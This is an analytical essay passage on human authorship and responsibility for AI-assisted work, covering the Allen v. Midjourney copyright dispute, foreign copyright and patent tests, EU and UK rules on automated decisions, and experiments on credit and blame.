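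In 2022 Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which shows women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing an opera. It won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. Allen applied to register it that September, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning Midjourney, but the Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used it. When an examiner asked for his prompts, Allen declined, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, but he said they covered the subject, genre, tone, colors, composition and period.

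Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time. He used a "variations" feature to get four more images resembling one he liked, and eventually accepted one. He then removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software. The examiner agreed that these edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering them if Allen disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath. Allen wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused and upheld its refusal twice, and Allen sued in September 2024.

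The government compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, which would not make the collector the painting's author. The Office had earlier cited a prompt for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, where the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

To show how much a prompt leaves open, the U.S. Copyright Office reproduced twelve images that Midjourney made from the same three words, "celadon owl pitcher". All twelve show a green ceramic owl pitcher, but the shape, shade of green and eye color vary. The Office argues that if one prompt leads to such different pictures, the person who wrote it can't have turned the idea into expression. Longer prompts had similar problems. One asked for a hologram of an elderly woman inside a *Star Trek* spaceship, but Midjourney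 produced a woman who wasn't elderly in a generic science-fiction setting.

The variation among the owl pitchers is good evidence that a three-word prompt leaves a lot undecided. Allen's prompts were presumably longer, and because he kept them secret, nobody can check how much of his picture they determined. A lack of variation also wouldn't show that the prompter had decided the details. If an engineer removed the randomness, the same three words would produce the same pitcher every time, but whoever typed them would have decided no more about its eyes than before.

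The government's other main argument is that Allen could only accept or reject a whole image. Nothing in the record suggests that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. The argument slightly understates his control, because the variations feature let him steer toward an image he had already chosen. Still, choosing among images gave him little control over their content. At four images per prompt, 624 prompts produce 2,496 images, and picking one of them supplies at most log₂ 2,496, or about 11.3, bits of information. Picking one of four variations adds up to 2 more. That is a tiny fraction of the information needed to specify a detailed picture, although Allen's prompts must also have determined some of what the picture showed.

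The government says its argument does not extend to newer systems, released since early 2025, that let people revise an image in plain English. If someone tells such a system to move one lamp and change nothing else, and it does so, the lamp's position could pass the test that Allen's image failed. The Office's conclusion about prompts is therefore specific to particular technology and could change without any change in the law.

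Labor doesn't earn copyright under *Feist*, so the 624 attempts don't help Allen. The government even counts them against him, as a sign that he had to keep trying until the system happened to produce something acceptable. That inference is too quick, because someone with an exact picture in mind would also need many attempts with a system that follows instructions loosely. So Allen may have conceived the image in detail but lacked the means to execute it, though the Office's test requires both conception and execution.

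### Chance and adopted accidents

Allen's lawyers rely heavily on the low standard for creativity in *Feist*. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), they argue in their motion that a picture that won a state competition can't be called "garden variety", and that the Office should not police a creator's methods. The government answers that it never found the picture uncreative. It objects that most of the expression in the picture, whatever its quality, came from Midjourney.

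Allen's comparison with photography is harder to answer. Photographers often benefit from luck, and, according to his motion, courts have never denied them copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the results. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* describes this as an accusation of a double standard. The government replies that photographers don't own everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, the court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders did not cover the pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

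That reply covers what a photographer finds in front of the camera, but not a moment captured by luck. The court in *Harney* said its case did not involve a photographer who had captured an unusual moment by chance. Suppose somebody photographs a street and later discovers a falling glass in the picture. The photographer gets a copyright without having planned the picture's most striking feature. Still, the photographer chose where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the shutter, and those choices fixed the view in which the glass appears. Allen would have to show that his prompts fixed something comparable.

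Allen also relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), which concerned engravings of old paintings in the public domain. The court held that the engravers could have copyright in their own versions. It added that this would be true even if a variation was accidental, caused for example by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder that made the engraver's hand jump. The author of such a variation "may adopt it as his". Allen takes this to mean that an artist can adopt results entirely outside the artist's control.

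The government reads the passage as letting engravers adopt only their own slips, and argues that it wasn't necessary to the court's decision in any case. Allen concedes in his motion that picking out a shell on a beach may not make it yours. The Copyright Office's 2025 report rejected "authorship by adoption" in similar terms. As quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the report says that however many times a user revises a prompt, the output still reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation".

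The government has to explain why it should matter that the jolt passed through the engraver's hand, which is difficult because an engraver has no more control over thunder than Allen has over Midjourney's random noise. The best answer is probably that the engraver made the rest of the plate, so the accident is a small departure within the engraver's own work. Almost all the expression in Allen's image came from the system, so there is much less of his own work for an accident to be part of. On this reading, an adopted accident can count toward a person's authorship only if the person also contributed expression of their own.

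The law professor Edward Lee supported Allen in a brief, which *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* summarizes. Lee argued that the refusal conflicts with the Copyright Act, Supreme Court precedent, and copyright's long record of accommodating new technologies and new ways of creating. He also told the judge that no federal court had yet reviewed the Office's test as applied to prompts. In *Thaler*, other professors urged the Supreme Court to hear the case, calling the Office's standard unworkable. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) reports that they gave Allen's 600-odd prompts as an example. "Unworkable" seems too strong, since the government says it has registered thousands of works made using AI. But the Office's conclusions contain no figure or rule that an applicant could use to determine in advance how much control is "sufficient."

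*Allen* was still pending on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and a similar suit over an AI-assisted image called *Suryast* had begun that month. A ruling in *Allen* may not settle how much human contribution copyright requires. The judge interprets the Copyright Act independently but defers to the Office on the facts, and could uphold the refusal simply because the picture contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material that Allen wouldn't disclaim. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only tell the Office to reconsider the application.

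### A threshold for each element

Each expressive element of a work either passes the test or fails it, even though the government writes that deciding authorship is "not a binary inquiry", which sounds like the graded view. Suppose a picture has ten expressive elements, and one person decides three of them while another decides six. The first person has copyright in three elements and the second in six, but neither is 30% or 60% the author of a single element such as the lighting.

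Copyright therefore applies the threshold view to each element, and the result for the work as a whole resembles the mixed view. Somebody who settled no elements has no copyright. Once one element passes, the scope of protection grows by a step with each further element that passes. The number of steps depends on how finely we divide the work, as it did when we scored the tenant's grant by its features. This matters less in copyright because nobody has to add up the elements. When somebody copies the picture, a court can ask whether the copy took any protected element.

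The test sets a very low standard for creativity and a high one for control. A tourist who frames a snapshot in one second meets both. Allen easily meets the standard for creativity, and the Office accepts that writing prompts can be creative, but in its view he fails on control. Many people find this result unfair. In much of the litigation, Allen relies on the low standard for creativity, while the government relies on the high standard for control.

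The test requires a high degree of control, but not complete control. Sarony surely didn't determine every fold in Wilde's clothes, and the man with the maps left the printing to somebody else. But the builder with the sketch left too much to the draftsman, who had to work out the plan. Roughly, the person's own choices must fix an element so fully that whoever carries them out has nothing of substance left to decide. This threshold doesn't change with the stakes, unlike Buchanan and Brock's threshold for competence. The Office also ignores artistic merit, so a prize-winning picture faces the same test as a doodle.

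### Applying the test to decisions

If we applied the copyright test directly to the tenant's letter, nobody in the benefits office would count as its author. The table compares that result with the important features each officer decided.

| Officer | Copyright in the letter | Part of the decision settled |
|---|---|---|
| Stamper | none | none |
| Checker | none, having written none of it | all five features |
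| Editor | none, since a changed amount is not expression | the amount |
| Selector | none, having picked a finished draft | part of the amount and the reasons |
| Rule-writer | none, though perhaps in the policy | the income limit |

The test doesn't distinguish the checker from the stamper because it concerns expression, and the expression in a letter is mostly its wording. "Grant her $900 over three months, because her illness caused the arrears" is an idea, which copyright doesn't protect, but it is nearly everything the tenant cares about. If a senior official said that sentence to a clerk, and the clerk wrote two pages around it, the official would have decided the grant even though the text was the clerk's.

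The reason for leaving ideas unprotected doesn't apply to decisions either. Copyright lets its owner restrict what other people do, so protecting the idea of an owl-shaped pitcher would limit what every other potter could make. Calling a grant the checker's decision doesn't prevent another officer from awarding $900 to somebody else.

Part of the distinction does carry over to decisions, because an idea can be too general to settle a case. A director who tells the office to "be generous this month" has given an instruction about as general as "celadon owl pitcher". A dozen different grants would fit it, and none of them would be the director's decision. For decisions, then, the useful distinction is between instructions that settle the features that matter and instructions that leave them open. The rule-writer's instructions do some of each. Comparing the tenant's income with the limit is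 close to the rote work that an author can delegate, but deciding whether her illness counts as sudden hardship is not.

Rejecting and retrying also gives a person more control over a decision than over a picture. Allen could settle 11.3 bits by choosing among 2,496 images, and specifying one of the 512 possible grants in the earlier example takes only 9. An officer who has already decided on one of eight equally likely amounts, and who rejects every draft until that amount appears, will need eight drafts on average. The officer will then have settled the amount completely, whereas the same method gave Allen very little say over the details of his picture.

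Adoption also matters more in an office than in copyright. Approving another person's work doesn't make it yours under copyright law, but officials regularly make decisions by approving drafts their staff prepared. They are adopting a conclusion, and a person can fully reach a conclusion by examining someone else's statement of it. The stamper hasn't done that. An officer who opens the draft first, works through the file and then agrees may well have done so, although this is harder to show than in the checker's case because the draft could have shaped the officer's view.

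Copyright's rule on independent creation is a better precedent for the checker. The Supreme Court remarked in *Feist* that if two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems, both poems are original. By the same reasoning, the checker's view is no less the checker's own because the draft matches it, even though the checker scored 0 on the information measures.

A test for decisions should drop copyright's minimal creativity requirement. An officer who grants an obviously eligible application has decided it, even though any competent colleague would have done the same. Copyright's rule that effort alone does not establish authorship is more useful, because the time an officer spends on a file is at most evidence that the officer understood it.

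An agency could also borrow the disclaimer. The editor might sign for the amount and state that the system had determined the outcome and the reasons, which would tell the tenant more than a bare signature does. But an officer facing a complaint would be tempted to disclaim too much, whereas copyright applicants are tempted to claim too much, as the Office believes Allen did. And when the Office left the pictures in *Zarya* out of Kashtanova's registration, their lack of an author did no harm, because anyone could then use them. A refusal still takes effect even if every officer has disclaimed it, so an agency that allowed disclaimers would need a rule that somebody must decide whatever the signing officer had not.

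## Other legal thresholds: foreign copyright, patents and automated decisions

Lawmakers and courts elsewhere have set different thresholds for how much human contribution is enough. Copyright and patent law apply these thresholds to pictures and inventions. Data protection law applies them to decisions about people, including benefits decisions, so it is the closest to the tenant's case.

| Test | What it measures | Minimum | If nobody meets it |
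|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese copyright | intellectual input and personal expression | choices that show in the work, backed by evidence | no copyright |
| EU copyright | free and creative choices | enough to give the work a personal touch | no copyright |
| UK rule for computer-generated works | who arranged for the work to be made | the necessary arrangements, creative or not | no author under this rule |
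| US patents | conception | a complete and settled idea of the invention | no patent |
| EU law on automated decisions | whether a person took a real part | more than a token review | decision unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK law on automated decisions | whether a person took a real part | "meaningful human involvement" | decision usually lawful, with extra rights for the person affected |

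### Prompts and settings in Chinese courts

In February 2023, a person identified in court papers as Li used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman at dusk, and posted it online. A blogger called Liu used it to illustrate a poem. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the picture's author and ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan.

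Li had shown the court how the picture came about. Li chose a base model and an add-on model, described the woman, the light and the photographic style in one list of prompts, and listed things to avoid in another. After the first image, Li produced three more by changing the weight of the add-on model, then the *seed* (the number that fixes the random noise from which the picture starts), and then adding prompts such as "shy" and "cool pose". Liu used the fourth image. In the United States, Allen has so far not obtained copyright in the image he made with 624 prompts.

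The judges accepted that the model had drawn practically all the lines and colors. They relied on the fact that Li had designed the figure through prompts, arranged the layout through settings, and made adjustments after the first image. When Li tried different prompts or settings in court, the model produced different pictures, so the judges did not consider the result "mechanical".

That demonstration proves that the picture depended on Li's settings, but not that Li controlled what it showed. Li changed the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199 and got a different picture, but nobody could have predicted how it would differ. There are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so choosing one supplies up to 32 bits of information, nearly three times what Allen supplied by picking one image out of 2,496, but it doesn't specify anything about the woman or the light. The prompts are better evidence for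 Li, although Li had copied nearly all of the negative prompt, which lists what the picture should avoid, from an online forum.

The judges also compared Li to a client who commissions a painting. The painter is normally the author, because the painter's own judgment goes into the work. But the judges reasoned that a model has no will of its own, so nobody else could be the author and Li was simply using a tool. The U.S. government makes the same comparison in Allen's case and concludes that the client isn't the author. The American conclusion seems to follow more naturally, since ruling out the painter as author doesn't make the client's instructions any more detailed. The Beijing judges also argued that copyright exists to encourage people to create things and that new tools have always required less of their users. This is a respectable argument for giving Li a right, but it has little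 bearing on how much Li contributed.

Later Chinese rulings have both granted and refused protection. A court in Changshu protected an image in the "half heart" case. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) contrasts that ruling with at least four American refusals. On March 19, 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, the first such refusal in China according to China Law Insight. The prompt listed a children's chair, a jelly texture, a cute pink butterfly shape, a glass texture and a light background (Technology's Legal Edge, *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright*, 2025). PYMNTS reports that the court found little evidence of creative choices and noted that the claimant could not reproduce the exact images with the same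 prompts.

The thin evidence of choices is a good reason to refuse copyright. The failure to reproduce the images is a weaker reason, because reproducing them depends largely on whether the software lets its user fix the seed.

Chinese judges have also become stricter about proof. In a later case, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim by a claimant named Zhou, who had no records of making the image and tried to re-create it during the lawsuit. SLW's *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort to claim copyright protection* explains that Zhou had used the software to describe the finished image, whereas Li had reproduced the original prompts and settings. According to Linklaters' *China*, claimants must now explain and provide evidence of their creative thinking, their commands, and how they selected and modified the results.

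A benefits agency could apply the same rule by asking officials for notes made when they took each decision. This could expose an official who rubber-stamps decisions and prepares reasons on the morning of a tribunal hearing.

In November 2025 a Shanghai court held that copyright did not cover a claimant's prompts. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026), the claimant had written six sets of prompts for fantasy jellyfish, butterflies and other natural subjects in the style of the artist Alphonse Mucha, and somebody else had entered identical ones. The ruling is compatible with *Li v. Liu*, which concerned the resulting picture, but it oddly means that a person whose contribution consists mostly of prompts may own the picture without owning the prompts.

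### Free choices and necessary arrangements

In the European Union, copyright covers only an author's own intellectual creation, which the EU Court of Justice explains in terms of *free and creative choices*. In *Painer* (2011), a case about a school portrait, the Court said a photographer can make such choices about the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle when taking the picture, and the developing technique afterward. In *Football Dataco* (2012), a case about football fixture lists, it held that labor and skill are not enough by themselves and that rules or technical constraints can leave no room for creative freedom.

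Li's prompt "golden hour" was a free choice of light, but the choice also has to show in the work. A European court would therefore still have to decide how much of a picture a prompt determines, as the American judge has to in *Allen*.

Neither the requirement of freedom nor the American requirement of creativity suits decisions, because an officer may correctly find that the law allows only one amount.

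The United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has an unusual rule for works with no human author. It treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the author's life plus 70 years. In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), about a video game based on pool, the judge held that the man who had designed and programmed the game had made the arrangements for the images on the screen, and that the player, who decided every shot, had contributed nothing artistic.

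By this reasoning, somebody who set up the drafting system could be the legal author of the tenant's letter without having decided anything about her case. The rule supplies an author where there would otherwise be none. An agency could do something similar by appointing an official to answer for every unsigned letter. That would help the tenant, but it wouldn't make the official the person who decided to refuse her.

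The British government may abolish the rule. In December 2024 it began consulting on whether to keep, reform or abolish it, and leaned toward abolition unless someone could show that the rule was beneficial. It is also unclear how the rule fits with the rest of copyright law, because a work must ordinarily be original to its author, and a computer-generated work by definition has no human author.

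### Conception as the test of inventorship

An American patent requires an inventor who *conceived* the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The inventor doesn't have to build it, but the idea must be clear enough that somebody with ordinary skill could do so without extensive research or experiment. A general goal or research plan isn't enough.

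When several people work together, courts decide who counts as an inventor using the *Pannu* factors, named after a 1998 case. Each person must contribute significantly to the conception or to making the invention work, make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what experts already know. This is about as close as the law comes to a pure threshold view, because everyone who passes is an inventor, however unequal their contributions. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), the court held that a man who had contributed to two of a patent's 55 *claims*, the numbered statements that define what it covers, had an ownership interest in the whole patent.

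In February 2024 the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) extended the *Pannu* factors to people working alone with AI. Under USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), such a person had to contribute significantly to every claim, almost as if the AI system were a colleague. The guidance added five principles:

- Using an AI system doesn't disqualify a person from being an inventor.
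- Merely giving the system a problem isn't conception, though constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be a significant contribution.
- Recognizing that the output is a good invention isn't necessarily enough, though changing it significantly or experimenting successfully with it may be.
- Somebody who designs or trains a system for a specific problem could be an inventor of what it produces.
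- Owning or overseeing a system doesn't make anybody an inventor.

The USPTO withdrew all of this guidance in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) confines the *Pannu* factors to collaborations between people. An AI system counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even if it generates ideas. For a person working alone, the only question is whether they conceived the invention.

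It is unclear whether this change makes patents easier to get. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the system proposes one with a method of making it, which the chemist reads and fully understands. Under the 2024 principles, the chemist would probably not have contributed enough to be an inventor. The 2025 guidance looks stricter because it requires the chemist to have the complete idea, not just a significant part in it, but the chemist has the complete idea after reading the answer. A human colleague who proposed the molecule would be the inventor. Here there is no such colleague, and the guidance compares AI systems to the books and conversations that inventors have always been free to learn from.

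Much depends on whether "forming" an idea includes getting it from a machine. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *USPTO issues superseding guidance on inventorship for AI-assisted inventions*, suggests that recognizing and pursuing a valuable output may now suffice, which would make the chemist an inventor. A court might well reject that reading, since the USPTO's guidance doesn't bind the courts. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, so the question may come up mainly when somebody challenges a valuable patent.

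Patent law's test of conception fits decisions better than copyright's tests do, because it concerns the idea, and someone else can do the wording. The checker meets it by having a particular solution to the tenant's problem before opening the draft, since writing that solution up takes only ordinary skill. A director who tells staff to be generous does not meet it, because that instruction is the equivalent of a research plan. The officer who opens the draft first is in the same position as the chemist, for which patent law has no settled answer.

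### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, as refusing someone money for rent surely does. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists the exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents.

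The word "solely" would be easy to evade if any human involvement took a decision outside the article. Drivers tested this in an Amsterdam case against Uber. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, without personal contact, and that they lost their income from the app. Uber argued that there was a "human in the loop", but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that the reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

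Because Uber had missed the minimum, it had to tell the drivers which factors had gone into the decisions and how much weight they carried, so that the drivers could challenge them. A court later found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported the penalties in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022, in a case that began with complaints from French drivers. The legal question was easier despite the much larger sum. The authority found no human intervention at all, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, so it didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful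 automated decision-making* says there is no final judgment yet. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

### Scores that somebody else relies on

In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether an automated score can itself count as a decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but called the details a trade secret and said that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

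The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

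The ruling's test is how much the machine's output influenced the result, rather than what the human did. It therefore covers a loan officer who reads every application conscientiously but still defers to the score, a case that the search for a token reviewer could miss. But statistics alone can't establish strong reliance, because a bank whose officers independently agreed with SCHUFA about every poor risk would also refuse nearly all of them. The information measures had the same problem, giving both the checker and the stamper a score of 0.

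It is less clear how far *SCHUFA* applies within a single organization. A benefits agency that runs its own drafting system can't send the tenant elsewhere for an explanation, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. An agency that buys its drafts from an outside company is more like the bank, which relied on another company's score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The word "solely" would stay, so the question of how much human involvement is enough would remain open.

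### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or don't count.

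Most solely automated decisions are now lawful if the organization informs people about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request, and lets them contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Because the tenant's file records that she fell ill, a British agency would have to meet those conditions to send her an unsigned letter from the rule-writer's branch.

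This arrangement gives an agency a reason to exaggerate its officers' involvement. Suppose it handles 100 applications a day. Reviewing each for 20 minutes takes 2,000 minutes. Automating them all, and spending 40 minutes on each of the ten that applicants contest, takes 400 minutes. Stamping them all at half a minute each takes 50 minutes. If stamping counted as involvement, the agency would owe nobody the four safeguards, so the fastest method would also give applicants the least protection.

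Regulators say that rubber-stamping an automated decision doesn't count as human involvement. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted on draft guidance between March and May. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the draft requires a person with real authority who understands the basis for the output and can challenge or override it. The final version had not yet been published on November 13, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

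Draft Dutch guidance from 2025 goes a little further. It says assessors must have the authority to overrule the system and must use it when the case warrants it, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). This is a better test, because an officer who has the authority to override may never think of using it. An agency could check whether officers overrule the system when they should by planting wrong drafts among those they review.

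Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO found many employers described their recruitment software as supporting decisions when, in practice, there was often no meaningful human involvement. European regulators will run a joint enforcement campaign on recruitment in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

The threshold has a drawback even when everybody applies it honestly. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the four safeguards don't apply once human involvement is meaningful, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A tenant therefore loses all four if the officer's involvement only just exceeds the minimum. Other laws may still protect her. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, notes that they often impose review and transparency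 duties.

### The stamper, the checker and the selector

In the next table, "enough" means that the officer's part would keep the decision out of the rules for automated decisions.

| Test | Stamper | Checker | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a symbolic act (Amsterdam) | not enough | enough | probably enough |
| No strong reliance on the output (*SCHUFA*) | not enough | enough | depends on the drafts |
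| Meaningful involvement (UK) | not enough | enough | depends on the drafts |
| An opportunity to influence (UK intelligence services) | enough | enough | enough |

The checker passes every test, provided there is some record of the checker's own view. Without that record, a regulator would see only that the officer approved every draft, and might reasonably suspect the officer of rubber-stamping them.

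The selector is harder to place because the tests treat the decision as a whole. A selector who has read the tenant's file has surely taken a meaningful part if the drafts differ in outcome, but perhaps not if all four are refusals. The same officer, working in the same way, could meet the threshold in one case and miss it in the next. It would make more sense to assess each significant feature of the decision separately, as the American copyright test does with expressive elements.

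The last row comes from the same British Act. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The stamper always has that opportunity but never uses it. The Act therefore treats the stamper's refusals as automated or not depending on the employer. This is coherent as law, because Parliament was deciding which safeguards each organization should owe people. It would make no sense as an account of whose decisions the refusals are, since the stamper does the same thing in both jobs.

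The tests for automated decisions determine whether a human took enough part to change which legal rules apply, and a person can do that without being the decision's author. Suppose a specialist reads the tenant's file carefully, corrects the system's figure for her income and sends the new draft to the stamper, who approves it unread. There may well have been meaningful human involvement, but neither person decided to refuse her, because the specialist settled only the income figure and the stamper settled nothing.

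An older rule in British public law concerns the official more directly. The *Tameside* duty, to which Huq's title refers, comes from a 1976 House of Lords ruling. It requires a public decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A stamper who signs a refusal without opening the file has plainly breached this duty. A court that found a breach could cancel the refusal and send the tenant's case back to an official, who would then have to decide it.

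## How people divide credit and blame for work done with AI

Lawmakers choose a minimum contribution to suit a purpose, such as rewarding creators or protecting applicants, so their tests may not match what most people mean by a person's own work. Experiments on credit, blame and ownership give better evidence of what people mean, because different ways of dividing up a joint product predict different ratings. People who treat contribution as a matter of degree should give a higher rating each time somebody does a little more. People who apply a minimum should give ratings that jump at some point. People who share out a fixed total should lower somebody's rating whenever the AI system does more, even if that person does the same work.

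### Owning a postcard

For the first experiment in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Fiona Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people in July 2022 to produce four postcards from New York. Participants wrote one without help, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose one of three AI drafts for another, and received the remaining one from the AI. The three tasks involving AI are close to the work of the editor, the selector and the stamper in the benefits office. Participants then marked on a line from "me" to "AI" who had controlled each postcard's content and who the text should belong to.

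Participants' sense of control fell more or less gradually. They felt most in control when writing a postcard, less when editing one, and less still when choosing or receiving one, with no clear difference between the last two. Their sense of ownership seemed to depend more on a threshold. They mostly felt that the postcard they had written was theirs and that the other three belonged to the AI, and the researchers found no significant differences in ownership among those three. In the linguists' terms, "mine" worked like "pure", because any help from the AI was enough to make the word no longer apply.

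The step could be an artifact of the design. The postcards were 100 to 200 words long, so an editor could change at most about 30% of one, and no participant contributed an amount between that and the whole text. A gradual rise in ownership would therefore also look like a step. Thirty participants are also too few to reveal small differences. Even for a given method, ten more points of felt control were associated with about two more points of ownership.

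The experiment also could not show whether people commit the pie fallacy, because marking the line meant dividing a fixed total between the participant and the AI. A participant who thought a text was fully their own and also fully the AI's could not mark that answer on the line.

Participants also uploaded their postcards to a website and entered an author. For each method that involved AI, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI, although most felt that the text belonged to it. Those who named the AI listed it only as a co-author when they had edited the text, but six of the seven listed it as the sole author when they had received a finished text.

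In December 2022 the researchers gave 96 new participants a menu of possible authors instead of a blank box, and 74% credited the AI. The menu is probably the main reason for the increase, though OpenAI had also released ChatGPT a few days or weeks earlier. The same participants received another postcard that they believed a person called Sasha had written for them, and 82% credited Sasha. The researchers report a highly significant difference, but their test statistic is larger than these counts allow, so the gap of eight people is only suggestive. Participants claimed slightly more ownership when they thought the ghostwriter was an AI, although they had written nothing in either case. Their claims of ownership therefore did not depend only on what they had contributed.

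### Giving credit to a partner

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 knowledge workers, all at IBM, about how much credit an AI system should get for its part in joint writing. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* reports that their answers depended on the amount and kind of contribution and on the quality and originality of the AI's work. According to Ye, it also mattered who took the initiative.

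People's judgments depend partly on how much someone contributed, which supports the graded view. They also depend on the kind of contribution, which suggests that people use more than one scale. The editor and the selector were hard to rank for the same reason.

He and colleagues also found that participants gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. One explanation is that people use credit as a reward, and an AI system has no obvious use for a reward. A participant in the postcard experiments gave a reason for naming Sasha that was unrelated to who wrote the postcard: "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?"

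### Less credit but no less blame

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the effect of AI on credit and blame separately. They had earlier proposed that using AI makes credit harder to earn but doesn't change the standard for blame. Their 1,802 participants, in four countries, read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post unaided, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model personalized on Robin's own past writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

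The table shows how the average rating changed, in points, compared with the version in which Robin used no AI.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalized model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The only statistically significant changes were the three falls in credit for the standard model and the two British increases in blame. In Singapore a programming error spoiled the comparison with unaided writing, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalized model than for using the standard one.

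The blame ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that Robin and the model share a fixed total of blame. If the model had taken a share, less would have been left for Robin, yet British participants blamed Robin more. Robin's credit may have fallen because participants gave some of it to the model, or just because Robin did less work when the model wrote the post. Some participants mentioned Robin's lack of effort or creativity when explaining their ratings.

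The personalized model involved no extra work on the day. The additional credit came from Robin's old posts, which suggests that people count contributions made in advance. This supports the rule-writer's claim to a part in the tenant's refusal, although Robin's posts, unlike the rule-writer's policy, were not written for the purpose.

Robin treats the post much as the stamper treats a draft. If people judged the stamper the same way, they would give the stamper little credit for a good grant and plenty of blame for a wrongful refusal. But the stamper does the same thing in both cases, and whether a decision is good can't change how much it is the stamper's own. So credit and blame can't both measure authorship. Blame seems the worse measure, because participants who blamed Robin often pointed to the failure to check. One said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

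### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

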